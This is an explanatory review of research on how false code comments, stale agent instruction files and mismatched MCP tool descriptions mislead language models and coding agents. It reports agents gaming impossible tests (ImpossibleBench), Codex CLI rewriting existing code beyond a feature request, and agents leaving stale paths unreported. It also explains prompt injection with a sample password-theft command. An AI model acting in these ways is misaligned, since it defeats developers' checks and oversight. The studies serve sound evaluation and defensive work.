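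The problem also affects the evidence that false comments predict bugs. In that study's overall totals for seven days, GPT-3.5 classed 5,052 of 86,631 records (5.8%) as inconsistent. If it made mistakes at the same rates as on the balanced set, about five in six of those 5,052 were consistent. In the paper's other set of counts, shown in the previous section, 11% of records were classed as inconsistent, which would lower the estimate to about two in five. Random mistakes would make the association between false comments and bugs look weaker than it is. If the model made more mistakes on complicated code, which also tends to have more bugs, the association could look stronger than it is.

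### Test pairs that never existed together

A dataset needs real inconsistent pairs as well as a realistic share of them. Panthaplackel and colleagues made their inconsistent examples by taking changes in which a developer had edited both a method and its comment, then pairing the old comment with the new code. Those two versions never appeared together in the project's history.

*DocPrism* tested C4RLLaMA, a language model that another group had trained on these artificial pairs. Its precision was 83% on a sample of the pairs but 8% on real Java code, where it flagged all 500 functions. Because it flagged everything, the 8% is just the share of those functions that had inconsistencies. The precision of *DocPrism*'s own detector fell much less, from 78% to 58%.

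One likely reason is that the artificial examples are comments that a developer noticed and updated. Developers missed the false comments left in a finished project, and those may be harder to recognise.

### Labels that assume the code is right

These datasets take their labels from what developers did to the comment. If C₁ is the comment before a change and C₂ is the comment after it, the rule is:

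- C₁ ≠ C₂: the old comment was inconsistent with the new code
- C₁ = C₂: the comment was still consistent

Panthaplackel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail in both directions, because a developer may reword a comment that was already true or forget to update one that has become false. *DocPrism* reports that people who checked a sample of this data found that 26% to 28% of the "inconsistent" labels and 8% to 12% of the "consistent" labels were wrong. The stricter check by Zhong and colleagues, described earlier, found that 45.67% of the "inconsistent" labels were wrong.

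The forgotten comments matter most for the base-rate calculation. If 1% of the 377,899 pairs labelled consistent were actually inconsistent, that would add nearly 3,800 cases to the 7,359 labelled inconsistent. If a detector flagged them, the evaluation would wrongly count them as false alarms.

The rule also has no label for faulty code. Suppose get_price() returns euros, as its comment states, and a programmer accidentally makes it return cents. The comment now contradicts the code, but the rule labels the pair "consistent" because nobody has edited the comment. When somebody later corrects the function, the comment still doesn't change, so the rule labels the pair "consistent" again. Training on such data does not reward a network for detecting the bug and may even teach it to ignore the bug.

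Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that every comment is true before the edit, and they check only whether the edit made it false. A detector trained this way can't tell a bug from a bad comment, because its training data didn't include that distinction. iComment tries to tell them apart by counting how many callers follow the rule stated in the comment.

Repair tools act on the assumption that the code is correct. Zhong and colleagues trained a language model to write a new comment that matches the new code. Two of the researchers judged its repairs on 150 test cases and accepted 65%. That figure measures how well the new comments describe the code, so an accepted comment may accurately describe faulty code. *DocPrism* therefore shows the developer the conflicting passages with an explanation, without changing either.

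Automatic repair could have permanently hidden the bug in the Linux driver. If a tool had rewritten the comment above reset_hardware() to match its callers, any detector run afterwards would have found no contradiction between the comment and the code.

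## How misleading comments affect language models

A language model often reads comments while doing another task, such as writing a test or completing a function, without being asked to check them. A false comment can then make the result wrong even though the model can also see the code.

In *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding* (2024), Macke and Doyle had models write unit tests. Incorrect comments made the models considerably worse at this task, while missing or incomplete comments had little effect, according to a review of such studies in *Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025).

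Later work also found that false comments do harm, but the evidence on missing comments is mixed. One study in the review found that including comments made no significant difference, and another found that most models understood long pieces of code better without them. Removing comments does more harm when they contain information missing from the code, as in Vitale and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment.

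### Predicting what a function returns

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models 1,279 questions, each showing a Python function and asking what it would return for a given input. Of these, 800 used short functions that another model had written, and 479 used people's solutions to programming puzzles. The code alone determines the right answer, so a model that follows a false comment answers incorrectly.

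The group deleted the original comments and then added misleading text of one kind at a time:

- **Generic false comments** next to loops, conditions, assignments and other parts of the function, such as "This decision point is irrelevant to the program's flow".
- **Print statements** with similar messages, which the program displays when it runs.
- **False hints**, which are comments that give a specific wrong answer, such as "The return value is 12".

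GPT-4o wrote the false text, and the researchers checked it. They also ran every altered program to make sure it still worked as before.

Each of the 17 models answered every question three times without writing out its steps and once after writing them out. The group also tested three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows the share of answers that were correct without misleading text, then the change in percentage points when each kind of misleading text was added. All 1,279 questions count equally.

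| Models | Correct without misleading text | Generic false comments | Print statements | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 models, immediate answer | 57.4% | −13.5 | −13.3 | −11.1 |
| Same 17 models, step by step | 77.6% | −11.0 | −14.6 | −4.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 98.1% | −7.3 | −2.0 | −14.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.8% | −4.3 | +0.3 | −18.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | −3.1 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
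| QwQ-32B | 95.4% | −3.7 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

When the 17 models answered immediately, generic false comments reduced their number of correct answers by nearly a quarter. Writing out the steps helped most against false hints but did little against print statements, because the models tended to copy the printed messages into those steps.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. When answering immediately, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 6.3 points to generic comments and 18.5 to false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 23.7 to generic comments and 8.2 to false hints. Larger models generally lost less than smaller ones from the same family. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are a poor guide to how much the models of late 2026 would lose.

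The conference version of *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a headline loss of 23.2%. In the earlier version, the same figure is a weighted average, with half the weight on changes to the code itself, such as uninformative names and added code that never runs. The figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of false text alone.

### Correct working and a wrong answer

In one question, a function starts with an empty dictionary, a Python structure that stores values under labels. It then adds entries for every number in its inputs, so for inputs containing 1 and 2 it returns a dictionary with entries for 1 and 2. Next to the line that adds the entries, the researchers put the comment "It has no effect on result's contents". They added another false comment, claiming that the function always returns an empty dictionary.

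GPT-4o traced the function step by step and worked out the correct dictionary, but its final answer matched the comments, as if the function had added nothing. The written steps did not mention the comments, so a person checking them would see a correct calculation followed by an unexplained wrong answer.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar mistake on a function that measures the longest alternating stretch in a list of numbers. It worked out the correct length, 4, but then gave the final value as 3, the number in the false hint.

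The reasoning model QwQ-32B failed differently. One function should have returned −1, but the hint gave 12. QwQ-32B calculated −1 twice before mentioning the hint in its reasoning. It then repeated the calculation many times, looked for numbers in the input that would add up to 12, wrote "I'm confused", and finally produced "Hmm" over and over. The run ended after more than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

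Such a collapse was rare. On the puzzle questions, false hints increased QwQ-32B's average reasoning from 1,518 tokens to 3,713 but lowered its accuracy by only one point. For o3-mini at high effort, average reasoning rose from 1,084 tokens to 3,767, and accuracy fell by 28 points. Some of its runs reached the 20,000-token limit, which may explain part of the loss. Still, more reasoning did not reliably protect accuracy, since o3-mini lost more to false hints at high effort than at low effort.

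### When a false comment helps

Lam and colleagues also reversed the task for the 800 short functions, giving the models a result and asking for an input that would produce it. On this task, generic false comments raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points when the models answered immediately.

The comments still influenced the models. Several inputs can produce the same result, and comments that dismissed parts of a function led models to choose simple inputs that avoided those parts. GPT-4o, for example, had to find a text and a list of rules that would together produce "HI~". It got this wrong without comments, but with them it noted that most of the operations supposedly didn't matter, looked for rules that would change nothing, and answered correctly. False hints still lowered scores on this task by 12.6 points.

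### Telling a model to ignore comments

Lam and colleagues found that telling three models to ignore comments and anything else in the snippet that wasn't code made almost no difference when the models answered immediately. GPT-4o answered 45.7% of the puzzle questions correctly with generic false comments and 45.9% with the added instruction, compared with 64.5% when there were no comments.

The instruction worked better when the models wrote out their steps. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 70.2% to 82.1%, about halfway back to its 92.1% without comments. When given false hints, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did at least as well with the instruction as they had on clean code. A tool can avoid the problem in this task by deleting the comments before passing the code to the model, but this also removes the true ones.

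### How models represent comments internally

Perhaps the models can't tell comments from code. Imani and colleagues looked for evidence inside three 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family: a general model, a coding model and QwQ-32B.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers gave the models Java files with and without their comments, then trained a simple classifier on the numbers from each layer to tell the two versions apart:

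p = sigmoid(w · e + b)

Here e is the list of numbers, w and b are values that the classifier learns, and p is the estimated probability that the file contains comments. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Trained on only 15 pairs of files, the classifier reached a median accuracy across the layers of above 90% in all three models. Javadocs, the formal descriptions above Java classes and methods, were easier to detect than short notes inside the code.

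CodeCrash tested the same three models, though Imani and colleagues used compressed versions. When answering immediately, the general model lost 14.1 points to generic false comments and the coding model lost 17.5. Both have a clear internal signal for comments, so mistaking comments for code probably isn't what misled them. But the signal only indicates that comments are present. Imani and colleagues didn't use their classifiers to compare true comments with false ones, so their study can't show whether a model detects that a comment is false.

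The researchers then changed the signal while leaving the text alone. They shifted the numbers in the direction that raises or lowers p:

e′ = e + εv

The shift is along the direction v, and its size, ε, is the smallest that brings p to 0.99 or 0.01. This shift should make the model process commented code as if it had no comments, or uncommented code as if it had them.

Performance changed by between −90% and +67%, but both extremes need qualifying. The 67% gain came from suppressing the signal for Javadocs while the general model translated Java programs into Python. There were only 12 programs, and the number translated correctly rose from three to five.

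When QwQ-32B revised code in response to review comments, its BLEU score, which measures how closely a text matches a reference, fell by 90%. When the researchers trimmed irrelevant material from the output before scoring, the score *rose* by 13.5%. The shift seems mainly to have made the model surround its code with extra text.

The coding model did better at translation when the researchers suppressed the general signal for comments in commented programs, and also when they strengthened it in programs without comments. They didn't compare these shifts with random shifts of the same size, because they considered earlier studies enough evidence that the method works. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the improvement depends on the comment signal.

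### Old code left in comments

Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, so they can restore it later. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found commented-out code in 84.6% of 6,403 popular Python projects. They restored a sample and scanned it with CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of defects, and found that 21.2% of the lines were defective.

The group tested whether coding assistants reproduce these defects in working code. From each of 1,000 Python files with a known defect, they removed the defective lines and added them back as a comment near the gap. They had two assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gap using either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then used CodeQL to check whether the original defect had returned. In one file, the commented-out code opened an encrypted connection without specifying a secure version of the protocol,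 and Copilot wrote new code with the same weakness.

The assistants reproduced the defects in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files even without the comment. With the comment, that number rose by an average of 21% to 25%, depending on the assistant and model. The largest relative increase was 58.17%, for Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the comment was three lines below the gap. In that case, the number of defective results rose from 416 to 658, an increase of 24 percentage points in the share of defective code.

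That position is also unusual. Huang and colleagues measured where commented-out code appears in real projects relative to similar working code. About 63% of the commented-out code was one to eight lines above the working code, and only 7% was one to three lines below it. In the more common positions, Copilot's average increase was about 8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12% with GPT-4o.

Harmless commented-out code led to fewer defects than defective commented-out code of the same length, so the content of the comment mattered. Deleting the second half of the defective code still left average increases of 10% to 32%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the assistants reason from fragments instead of just copying. However, the first half may already name an unsafe function, which would be enough to start the same mistake. Tagging the code as "<Vulnerable>" did not reliably help either.

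The instruction "Do not refer to the commented-out code" reduced the number of defects by at most 21.84%. It was tested with the comment one line below the gap, where Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 630 defective results without the instruction. A 21.84% reduction would leave about 492, still more than the 416 produced without the comment.

The experiment gave the assistants a good reason to use the comment, because it contained the lines missing from the file. In real projects, commented-out code is often an abandoned version. The defects were also less alarming than the security example suggests, as only 207 of the 1,000 were vulnerabilities and 340 concerned maintainability.

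### Trust as a reasonable habit

Trusting comments may be a sensible habit that models learn from code in which most comments are true. *DocPrism* confirmed contradictions in 11% of documented functions. If the true figure is 20% and comments give the right answer in the other 80% of cases, trusting them would be more accurate than the 17 models in CodeCrash, which were right 57% of the time when they answered immediately without comments. A reasoning model that is right more than 95% of the time would do better to trust its own calculation.

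This comparison overstates how useful comments are, because many true comments are too vague to determine what a function returns for a particular input. The studies described here also did not test how the habit arises. However, Imani and colleagues cite work in which models improved after training on more heavily commented code, which suggests that comments in training data are usually informative.

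A general expectation that comments are true can't justify every error in these experiments. GPT-4o had already worked out the correct dictionary when it gave the wrong answer, and an instruction to ignore comments should outweigh that expectation.

### Planted comments and ordinary rot

In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues present CodeCrash as a way to simulate messy real code, including outdated comments, but they also describe the generic comments as "obviously contradictory statements". The paper's list of limitations mentions that all the questions are Python puzzles about algorithms and data structures, but does not discuss whether the false comments resemble real ones.

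An outdated comment was once true, so it is often specific and nearly right. The generic comments in CodeCrash instead make sweeping false statements about many parts of a function. Results from these comments could overstate the harm outdated comments do, since accuracy fell as the researchers added more of them, or understate it, because a comment that dismisses an entire loop is easier to reject than one that is wrong about a single unusual input. The 13.5-point loss is therefore not an estimate of the damage from ordinary outdated comments. The false hints are more realistic, since a worked example in a real project's documentation can keep its old result after the code changes.

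A more realistic test would be to ask models what a function does when its comment is true only of an earlier version. Project histories contain plenty of these outdated comments, such as the one on nodeIds() that still described an array.

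## What coding agents do when instructions contradict the code

Instructions, like comments, become stale when a later code change makes them false. A stale instruction can do more damage than a stale comment because Claude Code and Codex CLI load the instruction file at the start of every session. The error can then affect every task in the project until somebody corrects it. For 24 days in 2026, the AGENTS.md file in Codex CLI's repository contained an instruction to update a document that the developers had already deleted.

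### How common stale instructions are

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an unmodified checker built for README files on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. The checker picks out words that look like names from code, such as function names and file paths. It counts a name as stale if the code contained it when somebody first saved the instruction file but no longer does.

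The checker flagged at least one stale name in 82 repositories (23.0%), and the typical affected repository had just one. Of the 18,048 names it could verify, it flagged only 230 (1.27%) as having disappeared. One of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged names by hand and found that 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear.

The 23.0% figure therefore overcounts what the checker looks for, but the checker also misses a lot. It ignores names that developers added in later edits. It also can't detect that "Use print() for progress messages" is out of date, because print() still exists.

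Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, looked at 452 of the most popular repositories on GitHub. In the median instruction file that named any paths, between 9.5% and 22% of those paths did not exist, depending on what counts as a path. Some of the missing paths may never have existed, and Gholinejad notes that a missing path doesn't necessarily make an instruction wrong. The paper also presents Gholinejad's own tool for keeping such files up to date.

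### Following the file over the code

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu tested what agents do when an instruction file contains a stale convention. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involved four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as showing progress messages with print() or recording them with Python's logging system. The existing code always used one convention, and the instruction file called for the other.

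The file specified print() in some projects and logging in others, and the other conventions varied in the same way, so a model's own preference couldn't explain a tendency to follow the file. The feature requests never mentioned conventions.

The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. Two of the four runs added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The added sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply.

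| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

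Without the sentence, the two agents together followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices, the code in 4.2%, and neither in the rest. With the sentence, they followed the code in 91.4% of their choices.

Claude Code usually identified the conflict and followed CLAUDE.md anyway. One of its replies listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. The exceptions were choices about how to store money and handle configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time.

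In 20 runs, Codex CLI went further and rewrote the project to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, although the request was only for a new feature. In one run, the agent replaced a set of named constants called Column with plain text values, and the project's tests could no longer find Column.

The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Xu and Wu restored those tests after each run, so a rewrite would fail even if the agent had updated the tests to match. The rewritten programs may have worked on their own, but any other program that used Column would have broken.

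Agents follow instructions less reliably in real projects than in these small ones. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories with the instruction files in force at the time. The agents followed instructions more often than not, but there was a sharp split between those they followed consistently and those they never followed. The study measured compliance, so a commit that followed an outdated instruction would count as a success.

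### The instruction hierarchy

Xu and Wu attribute their result to the way text reaches the model. The agent software places the instruction file in a user message, as if the user had typed it. Claude Code adds a statement that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The project's existing code reaches the model only later, in the output of the agent's file-reading tool.

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, under which a model should put system and user instructions above any text that a tool returns. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own.

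The ranking is meant to protect against prompt injection, where someone hides commands in material that a model will read. For example, an agent looking up an error message might find a web page containing a command to ignore its previous instructions and send the user's passwords to a stranger. If a model obeyed every command it read, anyone who could get text in front of it could control it.

This ranking depends on how the model receives a text, which is weak evidence of whether the text is true. The same people may have written CLAUDE.md and the code beside it, but only the code reaches the model as tool output. On Xu and Wu's account, a defense against strangers' commands therefore also makes the model give less weight to the project's own code.

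The experiment fits this explanation. The extra sentence is itself a user instruction, and it reversed the outcome while the stale file stayed the same. Claude Code's emphatic introduction can't be the main cause, because Codex CLI has no such text and followed the file even more often.

However, Xu and Wu never varied how the file reached the model. A simpler explanation would also fit their results: models follow a direct command over an example, such as a line of code that uses logging.

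As a partial test, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, wrote ten rules in a file called STYLE.md and placed it beside code that broke either four or all ten of them. Claude Code and Codex CLI don't load a file with that name automatically, so the rules presumably reached the model as tool output, just like the code. The agents still followed every rule that the code broke in all 39 trials.

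That result suggests that the route isn't the whole explanation. The route may still matter, because at least some of the tasks told the agent to reread the document, which may have given the document the authority of a user instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the cause was authority, the difference between prose and code, or the order in which the agent read them.

### Good, missing and bad standards

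Mohammadi and colleagues also measured how much harm a bad standard does. They gave agents a series of tasks with ten repeated decisions, each of which had a better and a worse option. For example, counting money in whole cents was better than using floating-point arithmetic, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly and so causes rounding errors. The existing code always used the better option, and only the written standard changed.

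| Written standard | Decisions scored | Share that used the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Required the better option | 1,125 | 100% |
| None | 1,065 | 33% |
| Required the worse option | 1,195 | 0% |

Each row comes from ten trials. A bad standard was worse than none, so Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting an outdated file rather than leaving it in place.

In the middle row, the misleading text was gone and the agents were surrounded by good examples that nothing contradicted, yet they chose the better option only a third of the time. In Xu and Wu's projects, an explicit instruction to follow the code produced 91.4% agreement with it. The projects and scoring differed, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that deleting a wrong line works less well than telling the agent what to do instead.

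### When the code is the side that should change

Xu and Wu's added sentence worked well on their projects, but they had decided in advance that the file would always be the outdated side. They describe no project history from which an agent could have learned which convention came first.

The same files could belong to a team that decided last week to switch from print() to logging and recorded the decision in CLAUDE.md, but hasn't converted the old modules yet. For this team, Claude Code's behavior without the sentence would be right, because it used the new convention in new code, left the old code alone and reported the mismatch. With the sentence, the agent would write more of the code the team is trying to remove.

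Xu and Wu's sentence could also spread mistakes. In some of the 39 trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, the document required good practice but the code didn't follow it, for example by storing money as floating-point numbers. The agents were right to follow the document in those trials. An agent following Xu and Wu's sentence would have copied the rounding errors.

The sentence therefore replaces one default with another. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, following the code is the better default only when the file is wrong in more than half of all conflicts. None of these studies measured that share. Tan's group found 60 inconsistencies between comments and code in 2007, and the comment was wrong in 27 of them.

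The request to report inconsistencies is useful whether the file or the code is wrong, because it gives the team a chance to correct either one. It raised Codex CLI's reports from 2 runs in 80 to all 80. A more cautious instruction could keep that request without saying which to follow, and tell the agent to ask when the choice matters. The agents in Xu and Wu's experiment couldn't ask because they worked unattended, so they had to pick one convention.

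A team partway through a change can prevent the conflict by describing both the old and new practices in the instructions file, for example: "New code uses logging. Older modules still use print() until we convert them." An agent that reads this has no reason to treat either the file or the old code as a mistake.

### Rules and descriptions

As a longer-term remedy, Xu and Wu also propose that developers train models to check descriptions against the code, since models are currently trained to treat both rules and descriptions as instructions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and an agent should follow it. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so an agent can check whether it is true. Anscombe's shopping list and the detective's record differ in the same way.

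People often write descriptions as commands. Xu and Wu think a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" records how the code looked when somebody wrote the line. But it could just as well state a decision about how future code should look, and the wording doesn't show which.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories, 26.3% of which had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder. Language models split these files into individual statements and sorted them. In the average repository, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as commands and pointers to other files.

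These shares are approximate. Zarzycki sorted a sample of 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models 82% to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description. The study also doesn't count how many of the rules are really descriptions worded as rules.

An agent that checked only the descriptions would therefore leave about 70% of the statements in the average repository untested. Many references would also be easy to check, since the agent only has to see whether a path exists. Rules are harder to check, partly because 74.0% of the instructions in these files come without a reason. An agent or a new colleague who reads only "Use print()" has no stated reason to verify, but if the line reads "Use print(), because our server discards log files", they can find out whether the server still does that.

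### Old paths and a test run without tests

An agent that follows a stale convention usually gets no warning, because print() works perfectly well in a project that uses logging. A stale path is different, since the agent will find nothing there. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real cases:

- **A test command.** The instruction file of pyflow, a tool that analyses Python programs, listed `pytest tests/ifds` as the way to run one group of tests. In July 2026 the developers moved those tests to another folder.
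- **A procedure.** The file of a project called aghub gave the steps for adding a component, and named a folder that had since moved.
- **A code location.** The files of cog, which packages machine-learning models, named the wrong file for one part of the program.

Developers had edited all three instruction files after the lines went stale, one of them 13 times, without correcting those lines. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects with instruction files had edited them after creating them, but an edited file can still contain old errors, as these three did.

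The researchers asked Claude Code to fix 22 bugs in the three projects, mostly small ones that they had added themselves. They ran each task with the stale line, with a corrected line and with the line deleted, using two models (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5), for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path:

| Case | Stale line | Corrected line | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
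| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The effect of a stale line depended on the task. Every bug fix in pyflow ended with a test run, so nearly every agent used the stale command. None of the tasks in cog required the file named in the stale line, and no agent looked for it. When the researchers deleted the procedure in aghub, some agents guessed the old folder from how the developers had organised the rest of the code.

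The test command failed but appeared to succeed. The test program, pytest, couldn't find the folder, so it ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second command, such as `tail`, which shows only the last few lines. The shell that runs these commands reports only whether the last one in the chain succeeded. Since the second command had worked, Claude Code didn't mark the step as an error.

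In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests. The printed output showed this, and the agents generally recovered. Across all projects, agents used an old path in 133 runs and went on to find the right one in 130 of them.

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. The clearest difference was in pyflow, where Sonnet took a median of 7.8 steps with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. That difference was not statistically significant after Mehtiyev and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. With the command deleted, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests and again took 7.8 steps. The differences might have been larger with harder bugs.

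No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents used an old path in 133 runs, but they mentioned the problem in the final report in only 21 of these and never recommended fixing the line. Their task was to fix a bug, so leaving the file alone was reasonable. But when the agent also fails to report the problem, the next session starts with the same wrong command.

Stale paths are easy to find because a short script can list every nonexistent path in an instruction file, although a person may still have to decide what the line should say. A script like this can't determine whether a team still wants print().

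### When the tests contradict the specification

In the experiments on conventions, agents usually followed the written text over the code, but tests can lead them to do the opposite. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks so that no program that met the written specification could pass. For example, the specification asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test requires it to reject 7.

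The instructions for the main results told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to change the tests or shape the code around them. An agent that obeys will fail the task. Any pass means that the agent has gone against the specification, so the benchmark's measure is simple:

cheating rate = impossible tasks passed / impossible tasks attempted

The ideal score is zero. In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that were based on real software projects and had one altered test, but only 2.9% of the equivalent short puzzles. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which used a different setup from the original study, measured pass rates on the short puzzles of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

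*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that in some tasks based on real projects, the alterations had completely broken the test files, for example by preventing them from compiling. It excluded 54 of the 348 tasks with one changed value and 66 of the 348 with an added contradiction. The older rates for these tasks may therefore partly reflect how agents handle a broken file.

Even so, the instruction hierarchy alone doesn't easily explain the results. The specification was part of the user's instructions, which also forbade working around the tests, so a model that followed the hierarchy should have failed every task. One likely reason for the passes is that developers often train coding models by rewarding them when tests pass.

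The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The loosest version gave the model conflicting instructions to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. On puzzles with directly contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the researchers replaced a loose version with the strictest one.

Letting agents stop and flag a task for a person also helped. On the real-project tasks with contradictory tests, this option lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

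## Tools whose descriptions do not match their behavior

An agent working inside a project can check an instruction file against the code, but when it calls an outside tool, it usually has only the tool's description.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A program called a server offers a set of tools, each with a name, a list of inputs and a description. The agent's software passes these texts to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The server runs its code and returns a result. The protocol does not check that a tool's description is true. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that a server on the user's computer runs with that user's permissions. It also cites an analysis of 177,436 tools created up to February 2026, in which tools that change something, instead of only reading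 it, rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

### What counts as a mismatch

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for thousands of tools whose code was public. They define a tool T as inconsistent as follows:

DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ stands for the tool's function and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings. Each has a described version (claim) and a coded version (act). A tool is inconsistent if its described and coded functions differ, or if the code has any effect missing from the description. A description that mentions a file change the code never makes would pass the second test.

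The paper illustrates seven types of mismatch with a tool for finding files:

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Searches cloud storage too |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
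| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared change | Search local files by name | First gives every user full access to the folder |
| Undeclared data leak | Search local files by name | Also sends the search text to a remote server |

Shi and colleagues count omissions and even vagueness as mismatches, because a model choosing a tool can't consult the code for missing details. This standard is stricter than the usual one for comments, which allows omissions.

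### Asking the question both ways

Their checker first collects each tool's main function, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels deep), and any calls that could touch files, the network or stored secrets. It then gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice, once to check whether they agree and once to check whether they disagree. If the two answers match, the checker accepts them. If they conflict or include different types of mismatch, a third prompt has the model weigh both explanations against the code and decide.

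Models are asked twice because they tend to go along with how a question is worded. To measure this, Shi and colleagues randomly selected 200 tools that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had cleared, then examined all 400 by hand.

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Do they agree? | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Do they disagree? | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

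When prompted about agreement, the model accepted more than half of the inconsistent tools. When prompted about disagreement, it flagged all of them, but also 53 of the 203 consistent ones. Its two answers conflicted for 153 of the 400 tools.

The checker's 96% precision should hold for the whole collection, because the 200 flagged tools were a random sample of all the tools it flagged. Its recall will be lower. Five of the 200 cleared tools (2.5%) were inconsistent, and the checker cleared 15,123 of the 17,030 tools it examined, so it probably missed about 380. That would put its recall near 83%, although five cases are too few for a precise estimate.

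The question about disagreement would also do much worse on its own than the table suggests. It wrongly flagged at least 45 of the 200 cleared tools. At that rate it would raise about 3,400 false alarms across the collection, which has only about 2,200 inconsistent tools.

The checker is weakest on ambiguous descriptions. In a second test, the group created mismatches by altering consistent pairs. The checker caught 26 of the 40 with ambiguous descriptions and 237 of the other 240.

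### How common the mismatches are

The full collection contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 2,170 of the tools had no description. The checker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total and 11.2% of those with a description. Correcting for the checker's errors at the rates above would raise the 11.2% to about 13%. *DocPrism* found contradictions in 11% of documented functions, but it did not count omissions, so the similar numbers don't show that tool descriptions are as accurate as ordinary documentation.

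Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4% of cases. Shi and colleagues suspect that developers describe features they hope to add. The four types of mismatched functions together made up 75.2% of cases, and undeclared effects made up the other 24.8%.

About a third of the servers (775) had at least one inconsistent tool, but the 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60.3% of all cases. This concentration is partly because servers with more tools have more chances for an inconsistency. Among servers with several cases, 66% of the inconsistent tools shared their server's most frequent type, which Shi and colleagues attribute to shared templates and habits. That figure is less striking than it looks, because the share is always at least 50% for a server with two cases. Still, one false description is a reason to look harder at the server's other tools.

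An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covered 10,240 servers and found substantial mismatches in about 13%. It compared the code with README files and similar documents, which aren't necessarily what the model reads, and did not consider overclaiming. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the method and ran it on their 197 confirmed cases, it detected 90.

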